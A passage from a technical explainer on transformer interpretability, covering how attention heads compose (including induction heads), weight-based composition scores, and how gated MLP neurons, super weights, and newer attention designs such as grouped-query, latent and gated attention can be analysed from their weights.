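MLPs and the unembedding matrix read the write in the same way, through W_gate W_OV, W_up W_OV and W_U W_OV.

V-composition makes two heads act like one. If head 1 and head 2 each attend to the previous token, together they move information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, with its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix, W_OV(2) W_OV(1). The example model has 1,024 heads, which form 507,904 ordered pairs of heads in different layers, each a possible virtual head. In the two-layer model they studied, removing all the virtual heads made little difference.

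The sentence about Mary and John gives two examples of Q-composition in GPT-2 small. Earlier work found that heads called name movers copy the correct name to the output. S-inhibition heads write into the name movers' queries at the final position, which steers their attention away from the repeated name. The name movers write into the queries of suppressing heads such as L10H7, which attend to a name more when a name mover has copied it. If you remove the name movers, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so the model's performance drops less than you would expect. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to two suppressing heads. An experiment that removes one head can therefore underestimate that head's effect.

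### An induction head, step by step

Induction heads are the standard example of K-composition. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head predicts B. The mechanism is easier to follow if we suppose that the residual stream has separate blocks of dimensions for a position's own token, the token before it, and the prediction.

1. **W_Q and W_K of an earlier head** make it attend to the previous token. At B, it attends to the first A.
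2. **W_V and W_O of that head** read A from the own-token block and write it into the token-before block at B. The stream at B now records both B and the fact that A came before it.
3. **W_Q of the induction head** reads the own-token block at the final position, which holds A.
4. **W_K of the induction head** reads the token-before block at every position. At B it finds A, so the key matches the query and the head attends to B.
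5. **W_V and W_O of the induction head** read B from the own-token block there and write it into the prediction block at the final position.
6. **W_U** turns that into a higher logit for B.

Step 2 is essential because if W_K read each position's own token instead, the last A would match the first A, and the head would predict A again. Trained models don't have such tidy blocks, but if the account is right, the product W_QK(2) W_OV(1), extended to tokens at both ends, should match each token with itself, and the induction head's OV matrix should copy. Elhage and colleagues found strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices in all the induction heads of their two-layer model. They had first noticed these heads because their K-composition was large, but a large product can have eigenvalues of either sign, so this was a real test of the account. The heads also worked on repeated sequences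 of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

Elhage and colleagues later corrected an error in their calculation of composition for that model and found that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The mechanism also appears in larger models with MLPs. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) traces a connection in GPT-2 small from the previous-token head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5. The two largest contributors to L5H5's attention were a query-side component for names and a key-side component for tokens that follow a name. Editing them removed the induction pattern entirely.

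Experiments that remove induction heads show that models rely on them. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to predict artificial sequences from examples in the prompt. Zeroing the output of every induction head reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, so something else must have contributed.

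A model has fewer induction heads when another component can do the copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if, on average, it puts more than 30% of its attention on the token to be copied. On sequences of 128 tokens, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 such heads, while similar models with a dedicated copying component had 4.

How attention heads compose also depends on how the model makes predictions. Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so an induction head at a blank has no visible token to build its query from. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds that in these models a first-layer head copies the neighbouring token's identity to both the blank and the candidate answer. The first-layer head's output therefore shapes both the induction head's query and its key.

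### Measuring composition from the weights

A composition score estimates how strongly two components are connected without running the model. Elhage and colleagues introduced it for pairs of heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends it to any component that writes to the stream and any later one that reads from it:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the writer's matrix and R the reader's, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For an earlier head, W is its OV matrix. R is W_QK for K-composition, W_QKᵀ for Q-composition and W_OV for V-composition. C lies between 0 and 1, and Wang shows what it measures:

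C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos² θ_kl

Here p_k is the share of the reader's squared strength in its k-th input direction, q_l is the writer's share in its l-th output direction, and θ_kl is the angle between those two directions. C is large only if the directions the writer uses most are also the ones the reader is most sensitive to. If you rotate one side at random, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, that corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

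Even well-connected heads can have low scores. If a writer and a reader in GPT-2 small shared 64 dimensions and used them all equally, C² would be 1/64 and C only 0.125. Wang therefore reports how many standard deviations C² is from its chance level.

Researchers disagree about whether to count strength. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that a few strong directions can dominate C, and that C changes when researchers simplify the weights before analysis. Their alternative, the projection kernel, measures only how much two subspaces overlap. If two subspaces share k dimensions and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals k.

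They tested both measures on GPT-2 small by checking how well the top-ranked pairs picked out 36 heads with known roles from the model's 144. Their measure averaged 0.395 out of a possible 1, against 0.265 for the composition score. It also did better on average in two other small models. But it compares W_O with W_K directly, so it counts key directions that no query matches. Wang uses W_QK as the reader for this reason. The test also scores a measure by how well it finds heads that researchers already know about, most of them from one task.

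### The communication map

Wang calculated C for every possible connection in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B, including connections to and from individual MLP neurons. In each model, C was more than two standard deviations from chance for 70–89% of the head pairs, averaged over the three kinds of composition. The table shows the percentage of pairs that were that far above chance and the percentage that were that far below it in some of the models.

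| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Pairs below the range are closer to perpendicular than expected by chance, so the later head is less sensitive than usual to what the earlier one writes. This is the most common result for V-composition in all seven models, and Wang does not determine why. In the two Pythia models with usable checkpoints, strong connections appeared within the first thousand training steps, and most of the reduced sensitivity developed later.

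Nearly half of all pairs scored above chance, so Wang kept only those that stood out from others of the same kind at the same distance in layers. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads in GPT-2 small. A standard clustering algorithm split most of the heads into five communities, and one community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's clearest induction heads. The strongest K-composition into each of those five came from L4H11, the previous-token head in the circuit traced above. Because the calculation used no text, this is good evidence that composition scores can find real circuits.

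Wang then tested how much the community contributes to copying. Each prompt consisted of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and Wang measured copying by how much better the model predicted the second half than the first. Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in the community with their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage, while doing the same to random sets of heads, matched in number and layer, removed a median of 1.9%. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so other members of the community must also support copying.

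The result for GPT-2 medium was similarly clear (93.4%, against 2.0% for random sets), but the evidence from the other models is weaker. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, too many to form a separate control set matched layer by layer. In GPT-Neo, random sets removed 64–97% of the copying advantage, so the experiment shows little about that model.

Wang also looked for directions in the stream that matter for induction across the whole model. The method scores each direction by its total coupling to the heads' matrices and the embedding and unembedding matrices. From the ten highest-scoring directions, it selects the two whose tie to position is strongest relative to their tie to token identity. Deleting this two-dimensional subspace at every layer removed 82–96% of the copying advantage in six models, while deleting two random dimensions removed at most 3%. For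 the three Pythia models, the selection step needed activations as well as weights, because rotary models have no matrix of position vectors.

However, the deletion damaged much more than copying. Loss on ordinary text rose by between 1.3 nats (GPT-2 large) and 9.7 nats (Pythia-2.8B). A rise of 9.7 nats means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 16,000. The two dimensions seem necessary for induction, but they are not specific to it.

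The map shows which channels the weights make possible, but Wang states that it doesn't show which ones a model uses on a given text. A strong connection carries nothing if the earlier head writes nothing relevant, or if the later head attends to other positions. For the Pythia models, the scores also leave out the rotation between W_Q and W_K.

A head can be strongly connected to later heads without being important on its own. L4H11 has the strongest K-composition into each of the five induction heads, yet removing it alone reduced GPT-2 small's copying advantage by only 1.9%. Other heads can presumably supply much of the same information. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a compatible result in a different model, where several heads in one layer shared the previous-token role and wrote mostly to different subspaces.

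## What do the gate, up and down matrices do in the MLP?

Researchers first worked out what the MLP's matrices do in models with the older design, which has two matrices instead of three:

MLP output = W_down f(W_in x̂)

The function f acts on each entry separately. It is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If r_i is row i of W_in and c_i is column i of W_down, the formula becomes

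MLP output = f(r_1 · x̂) c_1 + f(r_2 · x̂) c_2 + …

Each neuron compares x̂ with its row and adds its column, scaled by the strength of the match. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that this is almost the same as a key-value memory, a kind of soft lookup table. The rows are the keys, and the columns are the values that a match retrieves. The only difference is that a standard key-value memory applies softmax to the matches.

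(Methods for editing facts later used the same words for whole vectors. There, the memory key is the full list of activations that enters W_down, and the memory value is the vector that comes out.)

### Testing the lookup table

The formula holds for any weights, so it doesn't show that a trained MLP stores anything recognisable. To test whether it does, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia text. They picked ten neurons per layer at random and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25.

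They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. A neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. In layers 1 to 9 most patterns were superficial, such as a shared last word, while shared topics were more common in layers 10 to 16.

The evidence about the columns is weaker. Multiplying a column by the unembedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues checked whether the top-scoring token matched the one that came next in the text that most activated the neuron. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the chance rate of 0.0004%. The rate may be low partly because the lower layers represent information differently from the output.

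A layer's output was also rarely a single retrieved entry. A typical text activated 10–50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's output differed from the top token of every neuron in the layer. When at least one neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word like "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

### How a down column promotes tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked more closely at the columns. Let e_w be the unembedding row for token w, and suppose a neuron with activation m adds m c to the stream. Leaving out normalisation and later layers, the logit of w rises by m (e_w · c), so

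new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × exp(m (e_w · c))

If e_w · c is 0.5 for "coffee" and m is 2, the neuron multiplies the weight of "coffee" by about 2.7 before softmax rescales the weights to sum to one. The input affects only m, so the column promotes the same tokens in the same order whenever m is positive.

Annotators then looked for common themes in the top 30 tokens of sampled columns. One GPT-2 column, for example, had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. In GPT-2 the annotators linked 37% of the top tokens to a theme, against 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. In the Wikipedia model they linked 55.1%, against 22.7% for random vectors.

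The MLPs mostly raised tokens' scores rather than lowering them. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten most influential neurons in a layer gave a token an average score of 1.3 when it had just become the model's lasting first choice, and 0.1 when it had just lost first place. This suggests that the token lost because other tokens overtook it. The last few layers were an exception, with some strongly negative scores.

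An experiment on GPT-2 supports interpreting the down matrix's columns by their top tokens. Geva and colleagues picked ten columns whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3 while the model continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten columns picked by an automatic toxicity score lowered the share only to 52.7%, so the result depended on careful selection.

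Later work kept the sum over neurons but found that a column's top tokens can be a poor guide to what its neuron responds to. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, gave models with gated MLPs multiple-choice questions, one candidate answer at a time. A few neurons activated most strongly for the correct answer far more often than chance, yet the top ten tokens of the best neurons' columns had no visible connection to truth. This can happen because a neuron's activation depends on its input, while the top tokens depend on the vector it adds to the output. Whether MLPs store facts is a separate question that needs causal experiments.

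### What the gate adds

Shazeer's gated MLP replaces f(W_in x̂) with SiLU(W_gate x̂) ⊙ W_up x̂. The third matrix takes up parameters, so Shazeer reduced the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the comparison fair. These are some of the results on held-out text, where lower is better:

| MLP | Matrices | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1.677 |
| SiLU without a gate | 2 | 1.683 |
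| Sigmoid gate (GLU) | 3 | 1.663 |
| Product with no nonlinearity (bilinear) | 3 | 1.648 |
| SiLU gate (SwiGLU) | 3 | 1.636 |

SiLU alone was no better than ReLU, so the improvement came from multiplying two projections of the same vector. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) found the same pattern, with a final loss of 1.865 for both the standard MLP and SiLU alone, and 1.806 for SwiGLU.

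Nobody has fully explained why gating improves the MLP. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

Gating may not always be the best use of an MLP's parameters. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (Ge, 2026) tests this in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs. Ge used half of each small MLP's parameters for ungated neurons that square the output of ReLU, and kept the rest gated. This lowered perplexity by 0.3–1.7% in all 11 configurations of the main scaling experiment. In a smaller experiment, MLPs with no gating at all also beat SwiGLU. The largest of these models had about a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to bigger ones.

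A neuron's gate input is the dot product of x̂ with the neuron's row of the gate matrix, and its up input is the dot product of x̂ with the neuron's row of the up matrix.

| Gate input | SiLU(gate input) | Up input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −0.24 | −3 | 0.72 |

SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so when the gate input is negative, the activation stays small unless the up input is very large. When the gate input is positive, the activation has the same sign as the up input.

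This changes the lookup table in two ways. A ReLU neuron can only add its column, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, so the same neuron can promote a group of tokens in one context and suppress it in another. The neurons also no longer divide clearly into active and inactive ones. In Ge's largest model, about 86% of the squared-ReLU activations were exactly zero, compared with almost none of the SwiGLU activations.

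### Does the gate decide while the up matrix carries content?

The gate roughly determines whether a neuron acts. The direction that the neuron adds to the stream is always its down column, and the up row supplies only a signed number. The common summary that the up matrix carries the content is therefore misleading.

Even the first half has limits. SiLU(z) is z · sigmoid(z), so if g is the gate row and u is the up row,

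activation = sigmoid(g · x̂) × (g · x̂)(u · x̂)

The gate and up rows play the same role in the product on the right. Only the sigmoid factor, which lies between 0 and 1, distinguishes them. At a gate input of 6 this factor is 0.998, so the neuron essentially multiplies the two rows' dot products with x̂, and doubling either one roughly doubles the activation.

The two inputs also aren't independent, because both rows are multiplied by the same vector. In the extreme case where the rows are identical, both inputs equal the same number z and the activation is z² · sigmoid(z). This is never negative, so the up row no longer determines the sign.

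Most trained neurons are far from that extreme. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found that the cosine similarity between gate and up rows is usually close to zero, so the rows read different directions. The two rows could therefore have different roles, although perpendicular directions can still be active in the same texts.

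The up row also differs from the gate row in that you can reverse its sign, along with the sign of the down column, without changing what the neuron does. The sign of an up row therefore has no meaning by itself. Reversing the signs of the gate row and the down column does change what the neuron does, because SiLU treats positive and negative inputs differently.

### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze classify gated neurons by comparing what they read with what they write. Suppose the up row and the down column are both the same unit vector u. The neuron then adds SiLU(g · x̂)(u · x̂) u to the stream. Ignoring the rescaling by normalisation, this multiplies the part of the stream along u by

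1 + SiLU(g · x̂)

If that part is 3 and SiLU returns 0.2, the neuron adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the part grows to 3.6. If the down column is −u instead, the neuron subtracts 0.6, and the part shrinks to 2.4. Gerstner and Schütze call the first kind an enrichment neuron and the second a depletion neuron.

If the gate row is perpendicular to u, the neuron is conditional, because a different property of the text controls its effect. In one illustration, u stands for the prediction "review" and the gate row for the expectation of a verb. When the stream indicates that a verb is coming, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens any existing signal for or against "review", while a conditional depletion neuron weakens it.

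They sort neurons by two cosine similarities, with 0.5 as the threshold for a clear match. The shares below combine subtypes and are calculated from their neuron counts for OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 neurons.

| Class | Up row and down column | Gate row and down column (ignoring sign) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
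| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.24% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

A proportional change neuron writes along its gate direction, by an amount that depends on the up input. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that doesn't clearly match either its gate row or its up row.

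The pattern across layers was similar in all 12 models examined, which came from the Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The median similarity between up rows and down columns was positive in early and middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, about 25% of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal class, and about half did in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons. Plain enrichment was rare, so the claim that enrichment dominates the early-middle layers refers to the conditional form.

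Models differed in the details. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer were conditional enrichment neurons, and almost none were in the layers just after it. OLMo-1B had unusually many conditional depletion neurons, which made up 17% of one middle layer.

The threshold makes the orthogonal class look less structured than it is. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in size, so a neuron with a similarity of 0.4 counts as orthogonal even though its directions are far more similar than chance would predict. Gerstner and Schütze found that many neurons in this class lean towards enrichment or depletion. They also found that similarities were almost never close to 1, so the neurons add something related to a direction in the stream rather than only amplifying it, perhaps "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland".

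They suggest that the enrichment neurons add related information about a subject, and that the depletion neurons later remove what isn't needed for the next token. This fits the order of the layers, but they had not yet tested it by removing neurons. This order may also be specific to gated models, since earlier work on GPT-2 found depletion mostly in the early layers.

### Double checking

Perpendicular gate and up rows can respond to the same concept. For example, a gate row (1, 0) and an up row (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a concept that points along (1, 1).

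If both rows were (1, 0), the neuron would activate strongly on any input with a large positive first coordinate. With the two different rows, it activates strongly only when both coordinates are positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and they suggest that its greater precision explains why so many neurons have perpendicular rows.

One of their examples is a conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "well". Both of its rows respond when the stream already points to "well", and its highest activation in their sample was on "Oh" just before ", well". They chose examples that were in the last layers and easy to interpret, so it's unclear how common such cases are.

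### A neuron that still matters when its gate is negative

A depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B shows what you can miss by looking only at the weights. Its down column points towards "again", while its gate and up rows both point away from it. Because the two rows are similar, you would expect the gate and up inputs to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive.

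Gerstner and Schütze (2026) used *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, to record one neuron's activations on 20 million tokens of training text. In 67.7% of cases the gate input was positive and the up input negative, so the neuron was suppressing "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually something like "meanwhile" or "instead".

In another 17.3% of cases, both inputs were negative. SiLU then returns a small negative number, and multiplying it by a negative up input gives a small positive activation. These activations never exceeded 1.58, but the largest came where "again" was a plausible next word, as after "once", and there the neuron made "again" more likely. Someone who looked only at the neuron's largest activations, or who assumed that a neuron does nothing when its gate input is negative, would have missed this effect.

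### What if you drop the nonlinearity?

The gated MLP is hard to analyse from its weights because of SiLU. If you remove it, you get the bilinear MLP from the table of Shazeer's results:

MLP output = W_down( W_gate x̂ ⊙ W_up x̂ )

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that interpretability researchers had treated MLPs as impossible to break down because of their nonlinearity, and shows how to split a bilinear MLP into simpler parts. Choose any direction d in the residual stream and ask how much the MLP writes along it. With g_i, u_i and c_i for the gate row, up row and down column of neuron i, the answer is

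d · output = Σ_i (d · c_i)(g_i · x̂)(u_i · x̂) = x̂ᵀ B x̂

where B = Σ_i (d · c_i) g_i u_iᵀ. Only the symmetric part of B, which is (B + Bᵀ)/2, affects the result. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors v_k with real eigenvalues λ_k, so

d · output = λ_1 (v_1 · x̂)² + λ_2 (v_2 · x̂)² + …

This is exact for every input and requires only the weights. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few directions account for most of the MLP's output along d.

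For example, if the double-checking neuron has a gate row of (1, 0), an up row of (0, 1) and d · c = 1, its output along d is x_1 x_2. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1) respectively. The first eigenvector is the direction of the concept that both rows respond to, so the decomposition recovers that direction even though neither row points along it.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, applied this decomposition to toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. They found that a few eigenvectors often mattered most and that people could interpret them. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports more interpretable features with weight decay, which penalises large weights, and with noise during training.

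The bilinear MLP appears to perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU, at least in small models. In Shazeer's comparison, its log-perplexity was 1.648, against 1.636 for SwiGLU, which makes its perplexity about 1.2% higher. It still did better than ReLU. After fine-tuning, it scored 73.8 on the SuperGLUE language-understanding tests, against 74.6 for SwiGLU, and 83.8% exact matches on the SQuAD question-answering test, against 83.4%. Shazeer calls the fine-tuning results noisy, so these last differences may not mean much.

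The main drawback is that the decomposition is exact only for models trained without SiLU or a similar function, and Llama and most other current models use one.

### Single weights that a model can't do without

Most individual weights matter very little, but the down matrix can contain a few exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight in an early down matrix of Llama 7B to zero, and the model produced gibberish. Its perplexity rose more than a hundredfold, and its accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell to about the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights did far less damage.

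They call such a number a super weight. Entry j of the MLP's output is

output_j = Σ_k (W_down)_jk × activation_k

When a neuron has an enormous activation and a large weight in the down matrix connects it to an entry of the output, that entry becomes enormous too. Yu and colleagues use this to find super weights with a single run of the model. They look for a down matrix whose input and output each contain one enormous number. The position of that number in the input gives the super weight's column, and its position in the output gives the row.

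The huge output stays in the residual stream through the later layers, at the same coordinate for every prompt. When the researchers removed the super weight but restored this one number, the model recovered about 42% of the accuracy it had lost, so the super weight must also matter in other ways. Removing it also made very common words such as "the" more likely, so part of its role may be to make those words less likely.

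Earlier in 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues had described similar activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They found that these activations stay nearly constant across inputs, act like fixed bias terms, and draw attention to the tokens where they occur. This suggests that a super weight helps keep the whole network working rather than storing a piece of knowledge. Networks proved similarly fragile in later experiments that disabled small groups of neurons, with performance collapsing suddenly instead of declining gradually.

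A large effect from removing part of a model is therefore weak evidence about what that part represents. Zeroing a super weight, for example, makes the model fail at recalling capitals, but also at everything else.

### Can a single neuron have a meaning?

Many researchers doubt that the neuron is a natural unit, though much of this work treats it as one. If models use superposition, a concept can be spread over many neurons, and each neuron can help represent many concepts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes this as a central obstacle to reading weights directly, because a neuron's contribution depends on context. An early sign of the problem came from the first study by Geva and colleagues, in which annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron.

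One response is that the alternatives aren't much better. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports only a small advantage for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to find cleaner units than neurons. Gerstner and Schütze also point to work suggesting that interpretable features correspond to small groups of neurons, which can be as small as a single neuron.

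The classification by weights avoids part of the objection. Whether a neuron strengthens or weakens what it reads depends only on the angles between its three vectors, so you can tell which it does without naming a concept. The classification also covers every neuron, whereas an earlier scheme based on output weights covered only 1–5% of them.

But knowing that a neuron enriches a direction doesn't tell you what the direction represents. If the direction mixes several concepts, the neuron strengthens the mixture. The weights also don't show how often each combination of signs occurs. For the "again" neuron, the natural guess from the weights was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

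## Do the roles hold when models share, compress or add matrices?

Newer models change the standard layer in four main ways. They let several heads share keys and values, pass keys and values through a compressed vector, multiply each head's output by a gate, or replace one MLP with hundreds of small ones. In all these designs, queries and keys still set the attention weights, and values and output matrices still determine what information a head moves. The main change is how many heads or tokens use a single matrix, which determines how far an edit to it spreads.

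### Grouped-query attention

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. With long texts or many users, this KV cache can take up most of the memory. Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by giving several query heads the same keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so it stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer instead of 8,192. According to *AttSVD* (2026), Qwen3-8B has the same head counts, and Phi-4-14B has 40 query heads and 10 key-value heads.

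If head h belongs to group g, its two combined matrices are

W_QK(h) = W_Q(h)ᵀ W_K(g),  W_OV(h) = W_O(h) W_V(g)

The heads in a group can still behave differently. If the shared key encodes both whether a token is a name and whether it is plural, one head's query can weight the first property and another's the second. But in Llama 3.1 8B, all four heads in a group use the same 128 key directions and the same 128 value directions at the positions they attend to. An earlier component that writes only in directions that W_K(g) maps to zero can't affect the keys of any of the four.

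An edit to W_K(g) or W_V(g) therefore changes four heads. To change only one head, you have to edit W_Q(h) or W_O(h). Editing W_Q(h) can make the head ignore something in the shared key, but can't make it respond to something the key doesn't contain.

Sharing key-value heads among query heads makes predictions only slightly worse. Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, trained models of about 1.2 billion parameters with 32 query heads. Reducing the key-value heads from 32 to 8 raised perplexity from 5.004 to 5.030, and reducing them to one raised it to 5.057. The models with fewer key-value heads were also up to 15% smaller, which may account for some of the increase.

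### Multi-head latent attention

The Chinese lab DeepSeek compresses keys and values into a short vector c, called the latent, and builds every head's keys and values from it. It compresses queries separately. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main equations for head h are

c_s = W_DKV x_s,  k_s = W_UK(h) c_s,  v_s = W_UV(h) c_s

c′_t = W_DQ x_t,  q_t = W_UQ(h) c′_t

D and U stand for "down" and "up", but these matrices have nothing to do with the MLP's down and up matrices. Substituting one equation into another gives the familiar products:

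W_QK(h) = W_DQᵀ W_UQ(h)ᵀ W_UK(h) W_DKV

W_OV(h) = W_O(h) W_UV(h) W_DKV

A researcher can analyse these in the same way as before, apart from any normalisation of the latents.

The model can skip computing the keys. Since q_t · k_s = (W_UK(h)ᵀ q_t) · c_s, it can merge W_UK(h) into the query side and take the dot product of the result with c_s. It can also average the latents instead of the values, then apply W_O(h) W_UV(h). *TransMLA* (2025) points out that this amounts to many wide query heads sharing one key-value head. The same vector c_s serves as both key and value for every head.

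Rotary embedding would prevent this merging, because the rotation would sit between W_UQ(h)ᵀ and W_UK(h) and change with the distance between tokens. DeepSeek therefore adds a second, short key that all heads share, computes it directly from x_s, and rotates only that key and a matching part of each query. The score is the sum of the two dot products, divided by a constant. In *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), the latent has 512 numbers and the rotated key has 64, so the cache holds 576 numbers per token in each layer. Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, keeps this layout but doesn't rotate either part.

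Editing W_DKV changes the keys and values of every head in the layer, so an edit meant to change where heads attend may also change what they move. An edit to W_UK(h), W_UV(h) or W_O(h) affects only head h. If the model doesn't normalise the latent, a single coordinate of it has no fixed meaning, for the same reason that a single entry of a value vector has none in ordinary attention.

Little interpretability work has examined the latent. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model with 114 million parameters and a 128-number latent, and fine-tuned it on simple children's stories. They trained linear classifiers to predict properties of each token from either the latent or the full residual stream. In layer 12, the classifiers predicted whether a token referred to a character with 95.5% accuracy from either source. They identified the exact token 73.4%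 of the time from the latent and 96.5% of the time from the stream.

S and colleagues conclude that the latent keeps content and discards position, but their evidence that it discards position is weak. Using the latent, their classifier placed a token in the correct one of 16 position ranges 21.7% of the time, more than three times the chance rate of 6.25%, and its accuracy was only 37.2% with the full stream. They also found all five of the model's induction heads in layer 12 and suspect that the shared latent causes this clustering. They had no matching model with ordinary attention for comparison, so the cause is uncertain. The finding shows that induction heads can form when keys and values come from one compressed vector.

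### Gates on attention outputs

An attention output gate multiplies a head's averaged values by numbers between 0 and 1 before W_O:

head output at t = W_O ( g_t ⊙ Σ_s a_ts v_s ),  g_t = sigmoid(W_θ x̂_t)

W_θ is an extra matrix, separate from the MLP's W_gate. It reads the stream at position t, where the head writes, so the head can reduce its output when the information it gathered isn't useful there. Qiu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared more than 30 variants in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). The table shows some of their results for 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models trained on 400 billion tokens.

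| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Before W_O, one number per entry | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Before W_O, one number per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Before W_O, the same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Before W_O, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| On the values, before averaging | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
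| After W_O | – | – | 6.017 |

Extra parameters alone don't explain the gain. The best gate added 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through 16 more query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with one number per head added just 1.6 million and did almost as well as the best one.

Qiu and colleagues give two explanations for why the gate helps. The first is that it adds a nonlinear step between W_V and W_O, which otherwise act as a single linear map, so the head can compute more. This fits the result that a gate after W_O barely helps. The second is that heads benefit from being able to write almost nothing. A gate that can't go below 0.5 still adds the nonlinear step but achieves only about half of the improvement.

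The second explanation also accounts for the change in attention patterns, because heads with a gate no longer need to attend to the first token when nothing else is relevant. Gating the values reduced the average largest activation in the residual stream from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Massive activations can't be the whole reason heads attend to it.

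With a gate, the OV matrix is no longer constant. If each head has a single gate value, that value only scales the matrix. If each entry of the value vector has its own gate value, the matrix becomes W_O diag(g_t) W_V, where diag(g_t) has the gate values on its diagonal, so both what the head reads and what it writes can depend on the token at t. The eigenvalue test for copying then describes only one setting of the gates. Per-entry gates also make individual value entries more meaningful, because you can no longer mix them freely and undo the change in W_O.

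Several later models use output gates, including Qwen3-Next. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) follows Qwen3-Next's layout. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) both combine output gates with latent attention.

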